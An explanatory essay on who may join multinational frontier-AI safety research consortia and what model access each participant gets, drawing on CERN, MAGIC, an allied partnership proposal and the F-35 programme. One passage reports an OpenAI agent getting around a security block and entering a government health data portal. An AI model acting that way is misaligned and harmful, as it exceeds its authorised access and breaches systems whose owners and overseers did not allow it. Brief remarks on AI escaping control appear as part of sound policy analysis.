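# Who may join multinational research consortia on frontier AI safety, and who gets access to what

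## What a joint safety research consortium is and what its rules decide

A joint safety research consortium is a lasting arrangement in which several states, institutes or companies pool money, staff, computing power or AI models for shared research under agreed rules. It studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Safety research includes testing these systems for dangerous capabilities, finding training methods that make them more reliable and harder to misuse, and working out how to run them securely once the public has access.

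Proposals of this kind are often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed the idea in 2017, according to the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP. People have since used the label for projects as different as training a frontier model, building socially useful applications, and doing fundamental and safety research. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts with this label.

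One reason to do safety research jointly is that the risks cross borders. A model built in one country can help a user in another design a toxic chemical or write malware. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a country's regulation may fail to manage such risks even within its own borders.

Research on frontier models requires large amounts of computing power and access to the models, which belong to a handful of companies. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says a joint body would also need training data and other design materials. Many states have none of this. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 political leaders asked in September 2026 for countries in different regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted means of evaluating models. The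 signatories included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China.

A safety finding can also serve people who did not pay for it. A better test for dangerous capabilities, for example, helps every country where people use the model. Economists call this a public good, and each party tends to wait for another to fund it. Ho and colleagues see a joint project as a way to collect contributions. Their argument applies only to findings that anyone may safely read, which excludes some safety research, such as a method for eliciting dangerous behaviour from a model.

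### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, were probably the first to set out the idea in full. They acknowledged earlier calls for a large joint effort, but they worked out what the institution would hold, who would start it and what might go wrong. They named the institution the AI Safety Project.

The Project would pool computing power, engineers, researchers (including good ones who do not yet work on safety), and access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. It would follow the example of CERN and ITER, the multinational fusion experiment. Both are intergovernmental, but the Project need not be, since companies and civil society hold much of the expertise. The authors expected the American and British governments, the AI companies and civil society groups to lead at first, because perceptions of the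 risk vary widely around the world. In the long run they wanted broad membership, so that developers everywhere would recognise the results and use them. Safety findings would go to everyone. Members could collectively own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join.

One difficulty is that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Safety research may go best close to development, where researchers can see how engineers build the systems, and a company that loses its safety staff may build less carefully. The proposed remedy is to give company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project. They would then stay near the models, but would have duties to both their employer and its competitors.

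The other difficulty is that participants may copy what they study. A researcher with access could take a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to build another. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to refuse access, and a copied model could spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Project could restrict its membership, keep information in separate compartments, control how researchers reach the models, and review work internally. It could also give researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers who design tests or attack a model to find its weak points only need to send it questions. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, need the weights, but older and less sensitive models may be enough.

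The remedies are sensible but hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Restricting membership protects the models, but Ho and colleagues eventually want broad membership and do not say how the Project would get there. Chatham House also reports a concern that designing good evaluations may require the ability to copy a model, which nearly contradicts the claim that asking it questions through an interface is enough. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Project would be the best way to advance safety research.

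### What a charter has to settle

The charter of any joint safety research consortium must settle who joins, who votes, who pays, who sees what, who owns the results, and whom the other members can expel or cut off. CERN has had answers to all of these questions for seventy years and is a good example.

Consortia have different levels of participation. Members have full voting rights and full access. Associates have limited rights in return for a limited contribution, and observers may attend meetings and receive selected information. CERN uses all three levels and also makes agreements with countries that want to take part in the science without a seat in the institution.

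| Grade at CERN | Who holds it | What the participant gives | Part in the governing Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 25 states | A share of the budget based on national income | One vote |
| Associate | 11 states | At least 10% of what a member would pay (25% at first for states on the way to membership), and never under 1 million Swiss francs | A seat except at closed sessions, no vote |
| Observer | United States, Japan, European Union, UNESCO | In the case of states, usually large past contributions to the infrastructure | Open sessions only, no vote |
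| Cooperation agreement | Canada, China, South Korea and many others | Money or equipment, project by project | None |

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the unanimous consent of existing members to admit a new one, so any member can keep a state out. In 2010 CERN dropped its geographic restriction and opened membership to all states. Projects named after CERN may be less open. When the European Union announced its own "CERN for AI" in 2025, a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries, which could exclude Switzerland, where CERN is based, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

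CERN's members pay different amounts but have one vote each. CERN set their contributions for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs in total, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and Estonia less than 0.2%. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and the appointment of a director-general need a two-thirds majority. A member that falls more than two years behind on its payments loses its vote. A state that joins late pays towards the machines that the other members have already built.

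Scientists from outside the member states also use CERN's machines. At the end of 2024 CERN (2025) counted about 12,400 users, nearly four in ten of them at institutes outside the member states. The United States had 2,101, more than any member (Italy came closest with 1,657), and China had 472. These scientists gain access through their institutes, which sign a memorandum with CERN and the other participants on what each will contribute to an experiment. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, CERN spends much of its budget on building the accelerators, while the funding agencies of the participating countries, members or not, are responsible for financing the experiments. Member states therefore pay mainly for a say in what CERN builds, along with staff posts for their citizens and contracts for their companies.

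CERN can let non-members in because it has few secrets they could take. Its convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. Members may still withhold their own information if they consider that sharing it would harm their security.

A member may leave by giving notice, and two thirds of the members may expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Countries with only a cooperation agreement are easier to drop, since the agreement runs for five years and either side can decline to renew it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia and Belarus in 2024 by not renewing their agreements (CERN, 2023). It kept working with Russian and Belarusian scientists who had another affiliation, since the exclusion was based on institute rather than nationality.

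AI research differs from particle physics in that private companies own the models being studied, and those models have military as well as commercial value. Unlike a particle accelerator, a model can also be copied, and whoever copies its weights can run it.

### The ladder of access

For these reasons a consortium on frontier AI needs a finer answer than CERN's to the question of who sees what. What a participant may receive forms a ladder, with more to learn and more to lose on each rung:

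1. Published findings, which anyone can read.
2. Unpublished findings, such as test results and incident reports, which circulate only among participants.
3. Black-box access. The researcher sends the model questions through an interface and sees the answers, but cannot inspect the weights or the computations behind them.
4. Testing with safeguards off. The researcher questions a version without the usual protections against dangerous requests, to learn what the model is able to do.
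5. White-box access. The researcher examines the weights and internal computations, on machines that the owner controls.
6. A copy of the weights, which the researcher can run, alter and pass on.

Writers divide the intermediate levels of access in different ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels for outside evaluators: black-box access with minimal information from the developer, "grey-box" access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. The black-box level might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. The paper suggests the grey-box level for a release with a significant jump in capability.

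By that standard, a consortium that studies frontier models needs at least grey-box access, but most third-party evaluations still rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A charter that promises members "model access" without defining the term could therefore give them very little. The gap between black-box and grey-box access also weakens the hope, held in 2023, that researchers could do most evaluation work by sending questions through an interface.

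A participant's level of access need not match its grade of participation. An associate with a strong interpretability laboratory might get white-box access for one project, while a full member without such a laboratory only reads the reports. Having a vote does not secure access either, because the model's owner or the owner's government can withdraw it. This happened in 2026 to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In September, Bloomberg reported that the American government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. In October, the British government announced that its institute would again test models before release (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). No consortium was involved, but a consortium's members would have had no better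 protection unless their charter bound the American government or the companies.

### An invented example and four positions

An invented example makes the parties easier to distinguish. State A hosts the leading AI models and most of the advanced chips. B, C and D are mid-sized allies of A with real scientific and economic weight, but they cannot match A in AI. E is A's rival. Two companies in A, X and Y, own the models.

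Suppose A, B, C and D found a consortium on CERN's rules, and A earns 70% of their joint income. Unless the members agree on a cap, A pays 70% of the budget and casts one vote in four. Chatham House regards equal votes as a safeguard against any one state abusing its position. That is plausible at CERN, which runs its own accelerators. In this consortium, B, C and D can outvote A on the research programme and the budget, but they cannot vote themselves access to a model, because X and Y own the models and A's government can forbid the companies to share them.

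Suppose a researcher at a university in E applies to join one of the projects. CERN can admit a physicist in the same position, but this researcher might take home knowledge of how X trains its models, or the model weights themselves if the members give her that much access. If they reject her, the consortium's findings may have less influence in E, and the AI systems that developers in E build will still reach the other four.

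Proposals for who should take part fall into four groups. The most inclusive would admit every state, including E. The most ambitious related proposal is MAGIC, a single international facility that TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* would give the exclusive right to do high-risk AI research. A narrower plan would bring B, C and D into a consortium centered on A, like the US-led allied public-private partnership that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. A third would have B, C and D found their own consortium, so that their research depends less on A's permission. The fourth would strengthen the network of national AI safety institutes instead of building a joint laboratory. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counts that network among the most concrete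 results of the international AI summits.

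## The case for admitting every state, including rivals

The most inclusive position would open a consortium to any state that accepts its rules. It rests on the claims that a dangerous AI system harms people everywhere, whoever builds it, and that excluded states will either race to build their own systems or distrust the members' findings. If both claims are true, the consortium has to include the main developers, above all the United States and China, because their companies and laboratories must act on the findings.

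### From shared danger to shared membership

A recent incident is evidence that harm crosses borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was collecting Australian medical data when it got around a security block and entered the data portal of a government health institute. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report by Chinese state television. Australia, a US ally, learned of the intrusion almost three months after it happened.

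One break-in falls far short of harming everyone. The claim is more persuasive for AI systems that escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argued in the same programme that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. His reasoning is weaker for deliberate misuse, since a government may want AI that can attack a rival's networks.

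The claim about excluded states predicts that they will both race and grow distrustful. Governments race for economic and military reasons that a research body would not remove, and economists have built formal models to study whether sharing makes such a race safer. The evidence for distrust is more direct. In July 2026 the Chinese government launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, outside the United Nations system. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the founders. Chinese scientific societies also shunned the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, after it refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of American sanctions. Sixteen societies then founded their own group and condemned "exclusive 'small circles'", according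 to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*.

Exclusion cannot be the whole explanation for China's rival organisation, because the British government had invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes back to that summit, where Chinese scientists and officials saw the British and American governments announce theirs. Inviting China helped spread the idea of a safety institute, but it did not stop the Chinese government from building a rival organisation as well.

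Even if both claims hold, they only support admitting the few states whose developers could build a dangerous system. The case for admitting the rest is that findings carry more weight when more governments contribute to them, and that a developer could otherwise move to a country outside the rules.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis took this argument furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Their proposed treaty would allow only one facility to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. They suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run. Signatory states would order cloud providers to block any larger run, verify that other signatories did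 the same, and refuse to export advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The facility's researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. They would build stronger models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for new ideas. The members would have to lower the limit on computing power over time, as developers learned to train capable models with less of it.

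The United States and China might lead a first coalition, but the founders would need to commit early and credibly to letting every other nation join. To keep its research secret, the coalition would keep its computers off the internet, separate researchers into compartments, check their backgrounds, and monitor their private lives. Anyone who disclosed classified information could go to prison. Reviewers would vet research before anyone else, including researchers from signatory countries, could see it. All members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific results such as new medicines, since this knowledge costs almost nothing to pass on to another country.

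Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that open membership and secrecy conflict. They propose opening the moratorium to broad participation while limiting participation in the most advanced research. The facility would select researchers for their expertise, after security and conflict-of-interest checks, while considering international balance. They claim that states without access to the internal research would still have strong reasons to join, including economic benefits and greater global safety.

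Greater safety gives a government little reason to join, because a working moratorium protects countries outside it as much as those inside, so a government can welcome the treaty and leave its burdens to others. The economic benefits are a stronger incentive because the facility can withhold them from outsiders. The threat of losing access to chips is another strong incentive. Together these would probably persuade a country without frontier developers, which would only give up research it could not afford anyway. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for this view. Nearly every state has joined it, and most of them renounced nuclear weapons, which five members keep, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

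The United States and China would give up far more. In the example of states A to E, the government of A would have to shut down the most advanced work of companies X and Y, and the government of E would have to abandon its attempt to catch up. Neither is likely to do that without access to the only laboratory where the work continues. E's government would also want to be sure that A's engineers, who would probably make up much of the staff, were not sending results home. Both governments would insist on having their own people inside, so the facility would admit researchers from the two countries with the strongest motives to copy what they saw. The claim that states would join without access is therefore least convincing for the United States and China, the states that matter most to the argument.

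If the facility withheld a result as too dangerous to share, members without access would also be unable to check whether it was dangerous or merely valuable.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The American military concealed the project's purpose from the public from 1942 to 1946, although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, but it did not conceal it from Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. His case suggests that MAGIC's precautions might fail, and that admitting only allies is not enough to make a consortium safe.

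The proposal does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing national moratoria, which could grow into a treaty. In November 2026 President Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

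A consortium could also admit every state without the moratorium, by opening joint safety research to all of them and leaving national AI development alone. This is closer to what Ho and colleagues wanted in the long run for their AI Safety Project. Such a consortium could not stop a dangerous training run, but it would require much less of the United States and China. Their cooperation so far gives some idea of whether even this version is realistic.

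### What rivals have done together so far

Scientists have got further than governments in cooperating across borders. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. They included academics from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release by monitoring them and intervening when something goes wrong. It also identifies topics on which competitors could work together because an advance would give none of them much advantage. It compares them to rival aircraft makers, who exchange safety information.

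This is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts see the same problems. It is weaker evidence for a consortium, because people can agree on a list of questions without having to share the answers. The participants did not commit their governments to anything, and nobody had to give a competitor access to a model. The meeting involved only the lowest level of access, findings that anyone can read.

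The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since 2023, when their presidents agreed to a dialogue. Officials held a first session in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold talks between their governments, and in September they announced more definite plans in Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας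 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

These questions are difficult even for a simple warning line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff, perhaps from the existing safety institutes. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in the state television report of early October that he understood the channel was already running. That was probably premature, since Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported in the second half of November that its details were not yet settled.

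On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This plan is the most relevant to a research consortium because it would be a modest form of joint safety work. Six days later the American Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A consortium that gave Chinese researchers remote access to its computers could easily breach the same policy.

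Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted at the end of November that neither government had explained how it would work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Press accounts describe a conversation between the presidents, and it is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue or exchanged testing methods.

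Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-Chinese relationship allows. He argues that the American lead is large enough to be worth protecting but small enough for China's leaders to believe they can close it. The events of November fit his view. A joint laboratory with both governments as full members looks out of reach for now, and the practical question is whether Chinese participants could join in a lesser role.

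### The arguments over Chinese participation

The main reason to include China is that its developers build systems close to the frontier. A dangerous capability could appear first in a Chinese laboratory, and many of the leading developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. If these developers do not know or trust a safety method, a large share of the world's AI systems will go without it. Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He concluded that American companies must keep their lead, but these attacks are also a reason to want Chinese developers to test their models before release.

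China also has people who take the risks seriously. Andrew Yao, a winner of computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, has publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, has signed international statements on extreme risks from AI. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed domestic safety commitments similar to those Western companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

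The obvious institution to admit would be the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found that it existed mainly to represent China in international discussions and also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear set up to test models itself, although several of its members do. In its launch document, CnAISDA called for a system centred on the United Nations, in which national institutes would share best practices, and proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

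*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published before CnAISDA existed, suggested two ways to bring China into that network. The Chinese government could become an associate, with a place in working groups and access to selected resources but no vote. The Bletchley summit was a precedent, since its hosts invited Chinese officials to only some meetings. If associate status went too far for the existing members, they could admit individual scientists and institutions as observers. The paper named two individuals, Yao and Xue, and two institutions, a policy institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built a test of whether models help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

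Espionage is the objection governments take most seriously. To limit the danger, Adan and colleagues would share methods for evaluating national security risks only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence, and would try out new participants in narrow projects with a fixed end. Joint projects could also study Chinese open models, so that there would be no American weights to steal. The researchers' methods could still leak, especially techniques for drawing out abilities that a model does not normally show. But excluding Chinese researchers would not remove the danger, because a government that wants the secrets of X and Y can spy on the companies directly.

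Critics also doubt, with good reason, that any Chinese institution can be independent of the state. Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how CnAISDA relates to the government, and they note that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials. One member of CnAISDA, the China Center for Information Industry Development, provides services to the military industry. The Beijing Academy is on the American government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

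The consortium should give a Chinese participant only what it would be content for the Chinese government to read, and it should have other laboratories repeat any result that matters. It would then not have to rely on the participant's independence. Close ties to the state are also useful for one purpose, since a scientist who advises the government can carry a warning to people with the power to act on it. Screening institutions one by one, rather than admitting CnAISDA as a whole, would let the consortium accept the Shanghai AI Lab without accepting a body that works for the military industry.

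The remaining objection is that the Chinese government wants the seat for prestige. Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA largely because it wants to take part in global discussions, and some details support this view. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. But if the government values the seat, the other members can ask for something in return. They could require a Chinese associate to publish its safety tests, contribute staff or submit models for joint study, and end its participation if it did not. An institution that did this work would be a useful member even if it had joined for prestige. Adan and colleagues propose a similar condition for AI companies, which would have to keep their existing safety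 commitments to become observers.

These answers make a limited role for Chinese institutions reasonable, but they also weaken the original argument. Observers cannot commit their government or stop a Chinese company from racing, though they can help produce findings that Chinese developers might trust. Singer and colleagues suggest that safety ideas may last longer when each country adopts them through its own institutions than when a rigid international framework imposes them. If they are right, regular contact between scientists might achieve much of what advocates of inclusion hope to gain from membership.

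### Useful work and sensitive work

The case for admitting every state depends on whether researchers can separate useful work from sensitive work. If they can, a consortium can admit rivals to the useful part and lose little. If most of the useful work is also sensitive, rivals will either learn too much or have little worthwhile to do.

Rivals can agree on what counts as an AI incident without revealing how anyone trains a model. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much harder to share safely. Researchers need to know ways of breaking into a hospital's network to find out whether a model can do it, and a technique that brings out a model's hidden skills is as useful to an attacker as to a tester. So the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would either stay very general or come close to what both militaries want to protect.

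Hinton's argument suggests that loss of control is a better subject for joint research, since no government wants to lose control of its own systems. But even this work can't be fully separated from work that would help a rival, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better commercial product and a better weapon. Researchers have begun to sort safety topics by how much each would give away to a rival, and the case for admitting every state depends on which topics can be shared without giving away too much.

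Someone also has to decide which topics are too sensitive. If A's government decides alone, E's will suspect it of using security as an excuse to protect a commercial lead. If the two governments decide together, A's officials have to explain why a topic is dangerous, which may reveal part of what they want to hide. The members could start with a few topics that neither government regards as sensitive and add others one at a time, but this would leave the study of the most dangerous capabilities to each country's own institutes for years.

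## The case for a group of allies led by the United States

A smaller group of allies could study capabilities that would be unsafe to study with rivals. The United States already shares military intelligence with its NATO allies, and even more sensitive material with its Five Eyes partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An allied consortium would extend this trust to frontier AI. Its members would also start with most of what they need, since companies in the United States and countries allied with it carry out nearly every step in producing advanced chips.

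Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University set out such a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Besides doing safety research, his partnership would build computing clusters and train frontier models, so its researchers would study the partnership's own models.

### Belfield's partnership

The members would be the United States and allied liberal democracies, such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Companies would join as partners, including the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield leaves China out because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high.

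The United States would bring its AI companies, energy supply and security agencies. The allies would help cover the cost, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and some of them have things the United States lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the chips. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity for data centres. The allies' money matters only if the cost exceeds what American companies can raise, but their machines and factories would be hard to replace however much the United States spent.

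Access to chips is the main incentive to join. The partnership would commit in advance to buying the next generation of leading chips, then build a cluster with them and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, the partnership would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years. Chipmakers could eventually sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or for a time only to the partnership. The partnership would pass its older chips on to companies and agencies in member states. Private developers could still train their own models, but they would fall behind without the newest chips.

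Belfield would reinforce this with an export agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips in large numbers only if it followed agreed safety rules. Stockpiling would not help a country that refused, because each generation of chips is soon out of date.

The partnership could keep the finished model's weights and give members black-box access. Alternatively, it could send a copy of the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state, and inspectors would check that nobody copied the model further or retrained it for dangerous purposes.

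Under Belfield's strict security conditions, the clusters would be in the United States and American security agencies would guard them. RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, and only the top two grades would withstand a determined state. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached SL3, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. At the top grades, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones, disclose their finances and drug use, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. He expects such rules to slow research and make recruiting harder. Many government facilities also admit only citizens, and applying that rule strictly would keep out the British and Canadian researchers whose skills are one reason to include the allies.

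Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and a purely American one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second to the American project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and most of the favourable ones depend on the argument that the Americans would have to tell other governments what the project was doing. That would make it harder for a president to hide a plan to turn the models against opponents at home or use them for a surprise attack on a rival. Governments would also have to defend the spending in public and would want to see evidence before a risky training run.

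Belfield doubts that allies would get a vote on the project's decisions. Under majority voting they could outvote the United States, and a consensus rule could paralyse the project. He thinks the American government would more likely decide after notifying or consulting them. He also concedes that it may not want to share any access or benefits at all, though it would then have to pay for a more expensive and difficult project of its own.

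The allies' main power would be the threat to leave. That threat would be serious from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but weaker from Britain, because American companies can hire British researchers one at a time. Taiwan has the chip factories but relies on the United States for protection against China, as Belfield notes of the East Asian allies in general. Most allies could therefore do little to stop a dangerous decision, though they would probably hear of it early. So Belfield's argument about misuse works best for plans that depend on secrecy.

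Multiparty control, a technology Belfield describes, could give the allies more power. Chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, so each party would hold a veto. Belfield discusses this as a way to make smuggled chips useless, but the members of a consortium could also use it to govern their own cluster. A related design would give the allies less power, because each chip would need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working, and whoever issued the certificates could switch off everyone else's computers. The choice between these designs might matter more to the allies than the voting rules. Neither design was ready for use when Belfield wrote.

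### The F-35 as a precedent

Belfield's preferred analogy is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, through which the United States developed the F-35 stealth fighter with contributions from eight allies and with Lockheed Martin as the lead contractor. In *Joint Strike Fighter Attracts More Partners*, Kozaryn (2002) reported the prices that the Pentagon's head of procurement gave for the three levels of partnership. The last column compares these with the $70.1 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* later gave as the estimated cost of research and development.

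| Level | Partners | Contribution | Share of development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | $2 billion | 2.9% |
| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | $800 million to $1 billion each | 1.1% to 1.4% each |
| 3 | Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey and, later, Australia | About $150 million each | 0.2% each |

At these prices the eight allies together paid between 6% and 7% of the development cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, the whole acquisition cost roughly $400 billion, most of which went on buying aircraft. Belfield instead gives $400 billion as the initial cost of research and development, which would make the programme comparable in size to a future AI cluster.

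A higher level brought more technology, better chances to bid for subcontracts and an earlier place in the queue for aircraft. Britain had staff in the project office and helped choose the contractor. That gave it considerable influence for less than 3% of the development cost, although the Americans kept control of the programme.

*Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the partners also expected a defined say over the aircraft's requirements and access to programme data. The partners' companies had to compete for F-35 contracts, whereas earlier cooperative programmes had awarded contracts in proportion to what each country paid. GAO warned that political support could weaken in countries whose companies won too little, and that efforts to satisfy those countries could conflict with the programme's cost and schedule goals.

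Some partners did get substantial work. The British company BAE Systems builds the tail, and Italy has a final assembly plant. Japan also has one, although it never joined as a development partner. A 2019 production contract included 89 aircraft for the partner countries and 60 for other foreign buyers. A country could therefore obtain the aircraft, and even an assembly plant, without helping to pay for development.

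The partners' most serious dispute with the United States was over the F-35's source code, the human-readable form of its software. Britain wanted enough access to maintain and modify its aircraft without American help. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the technology it needed to operate the aircraft independently. He signed the next agreement that December after receiving assurances. In 2009 the programme's head of international affairs said that no partner would receive the code and that an American facility would reprogram their aircraft. The partners kept paying for software they could not inspect, and in 2018 they were prepared to contribute $3.7 billion to the next major version, according to the Congressional Research Service.

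Less sensitive information also moved slowly. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) projected that the programme would need far more export authorisations than earlier programmes, because American officials had to approve sharing information with partner governments and even asking foreign suppliers for bids. A research consortium that needed a licence for each exchange of results would lose much of the benefit of working together.

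In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkey had contributed to the aircraft's development and its companies made parts for it. American officials feared that the system would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that Congress had since restricted the use of public money to deliver F-35s or related equipment to Turkey.

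Parts of this history are encouraging for an AI consortium. Allies with very different budgets worked together for two decades under graded terms. The United States shared a good deal of sensitive technology with them but withheld what it valued most. The programme also had a way to deal with a member that became a security risk.

The United States kept the F-35's source code to itself. Withholding a model's weights in the same way would harm AI safety research much more, because researchers need the weights to study the model's inner workings, whereas pilots can fly the jet without seeing its code. Without the weights, junior members could only give the model inputs and study its outputs.

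An ally also keeps the aircraft it has bought, although it depends on the United States for updates and spare parts. A company, by contrast, can close a researcher's access to a model in minutes. Only governments buy Lockheed Martin's fighters, so the Pentagon has considerable power over how the company treats the partners. Companies X and Y, in the example of states A to E, sell their models to millions of people and don't need a consortium's money. A's government might have to compel them to take part, or let them profit from the joint work, as Belfield suggests.

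### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States and several partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks together. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a nine-government effort against risks involving China. The State Department lists ten governments: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The counts differ because the Financial Times list, as given in NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, omits Singapore.

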